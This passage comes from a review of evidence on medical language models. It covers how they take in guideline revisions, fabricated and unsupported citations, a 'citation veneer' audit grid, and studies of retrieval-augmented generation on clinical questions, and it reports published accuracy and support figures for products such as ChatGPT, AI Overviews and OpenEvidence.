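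Real guideline changes are subtler than those in either test. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions from successive editions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition, then asked for the current advice. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully included only 77.9% in its advice. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, typically failed by leaving out an important condition or getting the strength of the recommendation wrong.

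Qwen3-4B also kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and in 10.7% when the revision had changed how strong or certain a recommendation was. This content may not have come from the model's memory, since the prompt included the old recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered the overall rate to 4.3% but did not clearly increase the share of complete answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully include the revision. They judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect.

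## How often the cited sources support the answer

Most of the tests so far gave a model either selected passages or a fixed library to search, but patients and doctors mostly use finished products that choose their own sources. Researchers can only audit these products from outside, by asking questions and checking the citations. Some auditors check only whether a source exists, others check whether it supports the statement, and a few check whether it is good enough for the decision.

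The results depend heavily on where a product gets its sources. A chatbot that does not search generates references from what it learned in training. ChatGPT now searches the web for some questions but not others. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, draw on the open web. OpenEvidence draws only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, a news report on a dispute over how OpenEvidence compares with general chatbots. Pharmacy Times (2026) lists the JAMA Network, the New England Journal of Medicine, Cochrane and the NCCN among OpenEvidence's partners, so its library mixes guidelines with research. Unlike the NICE system, none of these products searches only guidelines.

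### Does the source exist?

In the largest recent test of a general chatbot, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from four guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. They then compared the 2,736 references in the 350 responses with the records in PubMed.

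The students who checked the references classed 195 (7.1%) as fabricated. Another 1,350 (49.3%) were correct in all seven details checked, including the title and PubMed number. The remaining 1,191 referred to real studies but had at least one detail wrong or missing. The PubMed number was wrong most often, in 37% of references, and sometimes belonged to a different article.

Only 28 responses (8%) had a reference list with no errors. If the errors had fallen on references at random, the figure would have been about 1%, so the errors must cluster in certain responses. None of the responses about hip dysplasia in children had an error-free list. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT-5 tended to cite well-known studies with distinctive titles correctly and to blend studies with similar titles.

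The 7.1% fabrication rate may be slightly too high, because the students also counted studies as fabricated if PubMed did not list them. A bigger limitation is that ChatGPT-5 could search the web, and nobody recorded when it did. The rate therefore reflects what a user of the ordinary product gets, but is weak evidence about how reliable the model's memory or its search is on its own.

Some earlier models did worse. ChatGPT-3.5 invented 47% of its references in the 2023 test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 19.9% of its references on mental health. But ChatGPT-4o mini invented only 7.9% on the hip fracture guideline, in a study that Bernstein and colleagues used as their template. They warn against reading the drop from 7.9% to their own 7.1% as progress, since the two studies used different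 questions and settings.

| System | Subject | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Short medical papers | 115 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Mental health | 176 | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | Hip fractures | 2,556 | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Orthopaedics | 2,736 | 7.1% |
| OpenEvidence | Five specialties | 4,979 | None confirmed |

How often references are invented can depend as much on the subject as on the model. In the mental health study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar topics. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that in neurocritical care, a small specialty, 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated.

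An invented reference can have a link that works. GPT-4o gave digital identifiers for 33 of its invented mental health references, and 21 of those identifiers led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A doctor who only hovers over the link, or opens it and glances at the journal's name, would not notice the mismatch.

The last row of the table comes from Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and confirmed no fabrications among its 4,979 citations, though three abstracts had attribution errors. If the citations were independent, finding no fabrications in a sample of that size would put the true rate below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

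*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a smaller study, directly compared systems on the same task, answering questions about a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations were fabricated, but 34 only mentioned a guideline, without enough detail for a reader to find and check it.

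Retrieval from a selected library nearly solves the problem of invented sources. But Lotan and colleagues note that they did not test whether the sources support OpenEvidence's answers.

### Does it support the statement?

The best-known test of whether cited sources support an answer is SourceCheckup, an automated method that Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published in 2025. They put 800 medical questions to seven language models, some with web search and some without, and asked for sources. Software then split each response into statements and downloaded the cited pages, and a language model judged whether the pages supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors who assessed a sample largely agreed with the model's judgments.

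In the SourceCheckup evaluation, between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the response. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. Peng and Feng conclude from these results that working links do not ensure a supported answer, even when the model retrieves its sources.

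The two figures for GPT-4o are easy to confuse because one counts statements and the other counts whole responses. A response fails if even one of its statements lacks support, so the failure rate is normally higher for responses than for statements. If the unsupported statements had been spread at random, a response with only three statements would have been fully supported just 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but slightly more than half of the responses were. The failures cluster in certain responses, as they did with ChatGPT-5's references, so when a doctor checks one statement and finds it supported, the others in that response are more likely to be supported too.

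All seven models are now old. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited a more current system, Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, the test that scores answers against criteria written by doctors. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, for a total of 24,060.

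The researchers could check only about half of these statements. Of the total, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational text. For another 10.9%, the readable sources did not support the statement but at least one cited page would not load, so the researchers left the verdict open. An open-source classifier called HallOumi compared each of the remaining 12,175 statements with its cited pages and found support for 5,735, or 47.1%.

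In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

The true rate of support is probably higher than 47.1%, because HallOumi, the checker, rejected good citations much more often than it accepted bad ones. Two people judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi correctly classified 51 of the 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 90.9%).

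The correction comes from medical screening, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true share of supported statements. The checker accepts some statements rightly and some wrongly, so

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

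and with the numbers for the AI Overviews

p = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

It is easier to see what happened in a table of 1,000 typical statements:

| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really supported | 432 | 135 | 567 |
| Really unsupported | 39 | 394 | 433 |
| Total | 471 | 529 | 1,000 |

The checker missed 135 supported statements and wrongly accepted 39 unsupported ones, so its count of supported statements was 96 too low. The formula adds 96 to correct this.

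The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because it depends on those 100 statements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. If HallOumi had wrongly accepted six of the 33 unsupported statements instead of three, the estimate would have been 50%. Each person also judged a different set of statements, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The correction also assumes that HallOumi makes errors at the same rate on all kinds of statements, which may not be true for long or technical ones.

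The test was generous in counting a statement (a paragraph or bullet point) as supported if at least half of its factual sentences had support. The figure also leaves out statements with no citation. If these are included, only about 40% of the factual statements had a citation that supported them.

Other researchers have found much higher support rates for AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues mention a test by the company that developed HallOumi, in which 67% of statements had support, and a study of non-medical searches, in which only 11% of claims lacked support. The second study used simpler questions and a different checker. HealthBench questions are longer than most Google searches, but when Agnoli and colleagues kept only the short ones, support rose only to 49.9% before correction. These results vary too much for any single number to represent the support rate of AI Overviews. Even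 at the top of the confidence interval, nearly a third of the cited health statements lack support.

### Supported answers are not always better

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's statements were supported and how accurate the overview was. The correlation between support and the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 320 overviews without any citation earned 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% for the rest.

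Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may have written much of the text from memory and made little use of the sources, or found matching sources afterwards. Either would make the citations unfaithful, but their data cannot confirm this. Part of the result also has a more ordinary explanation. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and false statements for only 11%, but checking whether each statement has support cannot detect omissions. Errors by the checker also obscure any relation between support and accuracy.

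Readers cannot take good citations as a sign that an overview is right. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific wrong or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

### Is the source good enough for the decision?

A cited source can exist and support the statement but still be the wrong basis for treating a particular patient. It may be a weak study, or a sound study of different patients. Auditors have measured how often this happens much less, because it requires clinical judgement as well as comparing two texts.

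Agnoli and colleagues scored the web pages that AI Overviews cited on signs of credibility, such as a named medical author and a disclosure of funding. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results from Google's ordinary search for the same questions. They relied more on commercial publishers like WebMD and less on hospitals and health services. But the differences in quality were small, and signs of credibility are weak evidence that a page's advice fits the person asking.

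The most direct evidence on a clinical product comes from pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart medication, including recommending a dangerously high dose. It also summarised research that did not apply when asked about managing a miscarriage.

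WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians, draws attention to the second kind of error. Most studies of OpenEvidence had looked at its answers but not at its summaries of the papers it cites. The summaries matter because, as in the miscarriage case, a doctor who clicked on the citation would find a real paper and would have to read enough of it to notice that it concerned a different question.

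Lotan and colleagues checked only that the references were real, so an audit like theirs would miss both errors, and the two studies don't conflict. The Wisconsin examples don't show how often such errors happen, which a doctor needs to know to judge how far to trust the product in routine use. But even one dangerous dose is enough reason to check every dose against the drug's label.

Adequacy also depends on where the patient lives. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including the United States, Kenya and Oman, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and stated their location each time. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. A recommendation backed by excellent American evidence can still require a test or drug that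 a Kenyan clinic does not have. The clinicians rated their own searches, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

### Several papers from one trial

Answers based on research papers often cite several papers for one claim, and readers naturally take four citations as stronger support than one. That is reasonable only if the papers report different studies. A large clinical trial can produce a main report and then years of further papers on subgroups, side effects and long-term results.

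Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of beating a placebo by luck in one trial. The chance that it does so in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. But if all the papers an answer cites report the same trial, the chance is still 1 in 40, however many papers there are.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take this into account. In one case, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, the model first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It then read either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and had to state whether this second paper independently confirmed the claim.

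GPT-5.5 counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts, and did the same in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease. Yet when the researchers showed it both papers in a separate task and asked which one came from an independent study, it chose correctly in all ten attempts for each case. The model could identify the shared trial when asked, but did not take this into account when it weighed the evidence. The failure was fairly narrow, since the model handled exact repeats well and treated papers about the wrong patients as irrelevant.

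In two later cases, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to group the evidence by trial. The instruction cut GPT-5.5's error rate from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave full credit to independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every attempt with or without the instruction.

The 14 cases were hand-picked, only five tested the shared-trial problem on its own, and the repeated attempts used identical inputs. The results show that a strong model can make this error, but not how common it is in medical answers. The researchers also did not test a commercial product. The fix is still easy enough to be worth adopting. Trials usually have a registration number, which a retrieval system can store with each passage, next to its date and source. The system could then show the doctor "four papers from one trial",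 which is more informative than four links.

### Grades beside the answer

In July 2026, OpenEvidence announced EvidenceGrade, a display that grades the strength of the evidence cited for each answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). According to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), it is meant to correct the tendency of language models to treat a small observational study like a randomised trial.

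EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, the grading scheme many guideline panels use. OpenEvidence argues that formal graded reviews, such as Cochrane's, cover only a fraction of the questions doctors face. It presents EvidenceGrade as a complement that extends grading to the other questions, and says it will keep showing expert guidance where it exists.

Grading the evidence is sensible when no guideline covers a question, because the doctor would otherwise see a list of links that all look equally good. A panel that uses GRADE sorts studies by type, but it also looks for flaws in each trial, checks whether the results agree, and considers whether the patients resemble those the guideline is for. Software has to make the same judgements in seconds, and a model that counts two papers from one trial as two trials would tend to grade the evidence too high.

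A doctor also cannot decide what to do from a certainty grade alone. High-certainty evidence that a drug works slightly better may justify only a weak recommendation if its side effects are unpleasant. And if OpenEvidence attached a good grade to research that does not apply, as in the miscarriage example, the grade would make a bad answer more convincing. The obvious test is to run EvidenceGrade on questions for which Cochrane reviewers or guideline panels have already graded the evidence and count how often the grades match.

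### Citation veneer

Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer*, gives the name "citation veneer" to answers that show citations, or what looks like supporting evidence, but whose content is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. Citation veneer differs from ordinary hallucination because the citations themselves mislead the reader.

Harada proposes an audit grid to help reviewers find such answers. A reviewer gives each answer six yes-or-no marks and writes them as letters, with a capital for yes:

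| Letter | Meaning of the capital |
|---|---|
| C | The answer is clinically correct |
| E | The cited evidence supports it as stated |
| N | Every number it needs is present and matches the evidence |
| H | It hedges, with words such as "may" or "possibly" |
| O | It has decorative or promotional styling |
| V | Veneer: the evidence supports it, but it is incorrect |

The first two letters determine the last. Harada capitalizes V only when an answer is wrong but its citation supports it, because a check of the citations would miss that error. For example, the answer that recommends 10 mg of apixaban twice daily for the 82-year-old patient links to the label's section on treating clots. The dose is in that section but is wrong for this patient, so C is small, E, N and V are capitals, and the tag is cENhoV. An answer that is wrong and unsupported would get a small v.

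A reviewer can arrange the tags in a grid, with answers from the same source passage next to each other. In Harada's demonstration, 6 of 31 veneer answers in one set came from a single passage on reviewing medications after a hospital stay. A hospital could use such a cluster, which an average over all answers would hide, to find the guideline section that its system handles badly.

The demonstration doesn't show how common veneer is, because Harada produced the answers with scripts rather than a language model. The scripts generated 120 answers in each of four styles from invented guidelines. In the style that imitated a rushed answer, the sources supported 93.3% of answers, 73.3% were correct, and 25.8% had veneer, but these rates reflect how Harada wrote the scripts. Harada also assigned every mark alone. The marks for numbers look odd, since 96.7% of answers in the most careful style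 were correct but only 31.7% earned a capital N. Perhaps answers that needed no number also got a small letter.

The grid also cannot detect veneer without someone who already knows the right answer and can mark C, and the doctor at the screen doesn't know it. The grid is therefore suited to testing a system with prepared questions. It gives a slightly wrong screening interval and a lethal dose the same tag, so a hospital would want to add a mark for how much harm the error could do.

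### What carries over to other systems

The results on invented sources depend almost entirely on a system's design. The 7.1% for ChatGPT-5 does not apply to software that can show only references in its index, whether the index holds guidelines or research papers. The finding of no invented sources for OpenEvidence also does not apply to a chatbot that writes its own references. A chatbot with web search falls between the two, depending on whether it searched and whether it copied or rewrote the reference.

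Even with a better library, a cited source may not support the answer, because the model can add a detail or drop a condition when it turns the source into a sentence. The same failure appeared when Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave models only guideline sections, so it probably affects every kind of system. The 56.7% figure for AI Overviews is a reason to test a system that quotes from 300 guidelines, but it is a poor estimate of the result, because AI Overviews have the harder task of condensing web pages of all sorts into a few lines for the public.

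A guideline library helps most with adequacy. The guideline panel has already weighed the trials, and a competent panel will have noticed when several papers report the same patients. Over-crediting the evidence is therefore mainly a risk for systems that retrieve research papers, including guideline systems that fall back on papers when no recommendation fits. A guideline library does not prevent a system from choosing the section for another condition or the advice for another country.

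A hospital can measure its own system's support rate without an automatic checker by having people check randomly chosen statements from the system's answers to its doctors' questions. They would need to check about 400 statements to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, or about 100 to know it to within 10. They would need to check more if they took several statements from each answer, because unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers.

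## Whether retrieval makes clinical answers more accurate

Researchers test whether retrieval makes a model more accurate by asking it the same questions with and without retrieval and comparing the answers. Measuring how often the citations support the answers does not show this. The results of these comparisons vary widely. Retrieval removed most of the errors in some tests, but it made the answers slightly worse in one of the largest tests graded by medical experts.

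### The pooled estimate

A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright combined the results of earlier studies into a single estimate of how language models perform on biomedical tasks with retrieval compared to without it. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cite the result as an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

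The odds of a correct answer are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is not. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, its odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise them to 2.025, or 2.025 / 3.025 = 66.9% correct. The ends of the interval give 64% and 70%. For a model that already answers 90% correctly, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to only 92.4%.

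The interval is fairly narrow, but it mainly accounts for chance variation, and studies of this kind have two other problems. One is that they use models of very different strength. Retrieval may help a weak model a lot and a strong one hardly at all, in which case the average would be wrong for both. Some studies also compare a retrieval system built on one model with plain versions of other models. Vollmer and colleagues found in their first experiment that GPT-5 with a guideline scored 34% higher for accuracy than five other systems, but four of those ran on different models, so the gap reflects both the guideline and the quality of GPT-5.

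The other problem is that graders can often tell which answers used retrieval, for example because those answers cite recommendation numbers. Graders who expect retrieval to help may then score them more generously. Pooling many studies with this bias makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Vollmer and colleagues ran a second experiment that addressed the first problem and measured the second.

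### Five models and one cancer guideline

The researchers wrote 50 questions from the 2021 German guideline on mouth cancer. Thirty-nine asked for a specific fact or the grade of a recommendation, and 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient. Five models answered each question with and without retrieval from the guideline. The search had a recall@5 of 92%, and the models received the top five passages.

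Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers. It compared each one with a reference answer from the guideline, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5, and flagged any hallucination. The researchers did not tell the judge which answers had used retrieval.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (95% CI) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
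| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |

Retrieval raised accuracy across the five models by 0.64 points and cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4%. It also nearly eliminated the differences between models. Mistral Small, which a hospital could run on its own computers, scored higher with the guideline than GPT-5 did without it.

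The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that strong models do not benefit from retrieval. Both already scored above 4 out of 5 without it, and DeepSeek's confidence interval barely included zero. On 25 additional questions from the same guideline, retrieval significantly improved both models, GPT-5 by 0.64 points and DeepSeek by 1.24. DeepSeek had more room to improve on these questions because it scored only 3.68 without retrieval. On 20 questions from a second German guideline, about a disease of the jawbone, the average gain across the five models was 1.07 points.

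Vollmer and colleagues also report that groundedness rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model. They count an answer as grounded if it cites a location in the retrieved text. A model that receives no text cannot do this, so the rise is not evidence of better answers. With retrieval, GPT-5 reached 89%, but Qwen and Mistral reached only 51% and 52%, so these two often gave an accurate answer that a doctor could not trace to the guideline.

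Better retrieval could raise accuracy further. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, it scored 4.96 and produced no hallucinations. That is 0.88 points above its score without the guideline, whereas ordinary retrieval raised the score by only 0.36. The search usually found the right section, so the irrelevant passages it also returned may have caused part of the shortfall.

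### Can the graders be blinded?

Three surgeons also scored the answers. Vollmer and colleagues first deleted every citation and every mention of the guideline's version to hide which answers had used retrieval. They then asked the surgeons to guess which ones had, and the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Length probably helped the experts tell which answers used retrieval. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words and those without it 484, and the retrieval answer was the longer of the two in only 4% of pairs. The researchers suggest that experts also recognise answers based on the guideline because they are more complete and specific. If so, editing could not blind experts without also making those answers less complete and specific.

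Retrieval raised the surgeons' scores by 0.61 points, almost the same as the judge's 0.64. This agreement only partly confirms the gain, because the researchers validated the judge against these same surgeons, and both could share a preference for answers that sound like a guideline. A preference for long answers cannot explain the gain, since retrieval made answers shorter. After adjusting for length, the gain was still 0.48 points.

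The fall in the hallucination rate from 42% to 4% is also less reliable than it looks. In the first experiment, the surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the judge later found them in 36%. The surgeons also flagged 7.3% of GPT-5's answers with the guideline, a higher rate than for three of the four open models without it. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's figures as replacing the earlier ones. The judge applied one definition to both sets of answers, so the direction of the change is believable, but its size depends on what counts as a hallucination. The definition included contradicting the reference answer, so the judge could have flagged a model for remembering advice newer than the 2021 guideline.

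### Other tests on guideline questions

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gain. The researchers wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the neck arteries. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it, while clearly wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The remaining answers were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm.

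GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it was the only one the researchers tested without retrieval. The best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. The rest of its answers were inaccurate or wrong, even though the questions came from the guidelines in the index.

One of the researchers then looked for the cause of every wrong answer from the four retrieval systems. In 40 of 50 cases (80%), the search had failed to supply the right text. For example, it did not distinguish surgery on the neck artery from placing a stent in it, or it returned tables that the extraction software had made unreadable. The models misread adequate text in only eight cases, so a better search would have prevented more of these errors than a better model.

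The search by words also did slightly better than the searches by meaning here. BM25 had the right passage in its top five results for 82.0% of test questions, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding model. In the NICE study, search by meaning did much better. Language may partly explain why the results differ, since the guidelines here were in German, but the two studies also used different embedding models and split their documents differently.

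Lewis, Thio and colleagues tested the NICE system on 70 questions with answers from the guidelines. They report that retrieval raised the "faithfulness" of the model o4-mini from 34.8% to 99.5%. This score measures groundedness, as the share of an answer's claims that the guideline text supports. A model without retrieval is not given that text, so it loses points for any true statement the text does not contain. The rise shows that o4-mini stayed close to NICE's guidance when given the passages, but it does not mean that 65% of its claims without retrieval were false.

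Claude Sonnet 4's faithfulness was 58.9% when it answered from memory, 88.3% when it could search the NICE website, and 99.1% with the purpose-built index. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the model search the NICE website.

Seven NHS clinicians also rated the answers to the 70 questions. They gave GPT-4.1 with retrieval 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini with retrieval 96.6%. On average, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe, mainly because the answers left out details such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The clinicians did not rate any answers written without retrieval, so the scores don't measure how much retrieval helped.

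### Experts check every step

The main evidence against retrieval comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answer 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half were questions that patients had sent to doctors online, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen experts then made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the statements in the answers.

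The library was far larger than a single guideline, with 23.9 million PubMed articles along with clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and Wikipedia. For each question, the search returned 16 passages, which the experts compared with a list of statements that a correct answer had to include. Only 22% of the passages supported any of the required statements, even partly. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages supported 33% of the required statements.

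The models were also poor at picking out the useful passages. Of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available, and Llama cited just over a quarter.

The experts then graded the answers:

| Measure | GPT-4o, change with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 points | −1.0 points |
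| Statements that were correct | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers with every required statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Required statements included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

GPT-4o's drop from 68% to 62% of answers is less serious than it sounds, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and a single error makes an answer fail this measure. Most of the changes are small, and some could be due to chance. But all eight are declines, which is hard to reconcile with retrieval reliably making answers more accurate.

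Some of the errors show how a retrieved passage can mislead a model. GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, then called it abnormal after reading a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 for a different situation. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved studies had used that dose. Asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, Llama described Poison Ivy, the Batman comics character, after the search returned passages about her.

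Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A current model would be less likely to make errors such as confusing a rash with a comic-book villain. It also has more built-in knowledge, so a retrieved passage would help it less. The drops for GPT-4o and Llama are therefore a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. The finding about the search depends less on the model, because the search ran before either model wrote anything.

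### Filtering and rewriting

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a version of Llama trained on the experts' judgements filtered out passages it classified as irrelevant. In the second, the model drafted an answer, which the system used as the search query. A draft contains medical terms that a patient's question may lack. In one test, the filter classified 13% of passages as relevant when the system searched with the original questions, and 32% when it searched with the drafts.

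They tested the remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama when the search returned 32 passages:

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 |

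Llama gained 12 points on MedMCQA, a result the paper highlights, but nine of those points came from ordinary retrieval. The remedies mattered more on MedQA, where they turned a loss from ordinary retrieval into a clear gain. GPT-4o's best gains were 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the two sets where it scored lowest. It did not improve on the other three, where it already answered 86% to 93% correctly without retrieval. These results are the best of six settings for the number of passages, so a hospital that had to choose a setting in advance might see smaller gains.

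### When the search returns the answer

Retrieval helped a lot with the German guidelines but not at all in the study by Kim and colleagues. One explanation is that researchers wrote the guideline questions from the indexed document, so every question had an answer there. Patients and doctors ask about whatever is troubling them, which the indexed documents may not cover.

The results within Kim and colleagues' study partly support this. When a retrieved passage supported a required statement and the model cited that passage, retrieval made the model more likely to include the statement. Llama's inclusion rate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and GPT-4o's from 68.2% to 71.7%. Retrieval lowered the rate for statements that no retrieved passage supported, from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama and from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o. The models had apparently left out things they knew because the passages did not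 mention them.

These figures give a rough idea of how good a search has to be. Let c be the share of required statements for which the search finds support. If the model uses that support whenever it is available, then

net change = c × gain − (1 − c) × loss

and retrieval breaks even when

c = loss / (gain + loss)

For Llama, the gain is 6.4 points and the loss 6.5, so c has to be at least 6.5 / 12.9 = 50%. For GPT-4o, the minimum is 2.1 / 5.6 = 38%. The search in this study reached 33%, below both thresholds, while the search of the mouth cancer guideline had a recall of 92%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because models sometimes failed to use a useful passage, and their answers got worse in those cases too. Sorting the statements by whether the model cited a passage may also exaggerate the gain, since a model is more likely to cite evidence for something it was already going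 to include.

So a library that contains the answer helps only if the search returns it. Kim and colleagues' library was so large that it must have contained the answers to many of the questions for which the search found nothing. In Vach and colleagues' study, the index contained every answer, but the search still caused most of the errors. A small library of guidelines helps because it contains fewer misleading passages. It also helps when the questions share the guideline's wording, as they did in the NICE test.

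The benefit of retrieval also depends on how well the model answers without it. The grade of a recommendation in a German guideline is hard to answer from memory, so even an imperfect search helps. Patients' questions are often about common conditions, which large models already answer well, so a retrieved passage has more room to make the answer worse than to improve it. The results for mouth cancer fit this explanation because the models with the lowest scores gained most, but high-scoring models also had less room to improve on the scale, which would produce the same pattern.

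The studies differ in too many other ways to separate these causes. Vollmer and colleagues reranked their results and gave the models five passages, while Kim and colleagues used an older search model and gave them 16. Retrieval can also improve answers to open questions if the system is carefully designed. The eye-care system of Chen, Cui and Cao, which rewrites questions and discards irrelevant pages, beat GPT-5.2 alone on hard HealthBench questions. A proper test would compare results on questions written from the library with results on questions from doctors, using the same model and search system for both.

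### Clinical products against general chatbots

Doctors choose between products, and the best-known comparison of products appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, compared two tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. They used 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, and 100 that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve doctors graded the answers to this last set without knowing which system had written them, with three doctors for each answer. Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site Heise, reports these scores:

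| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
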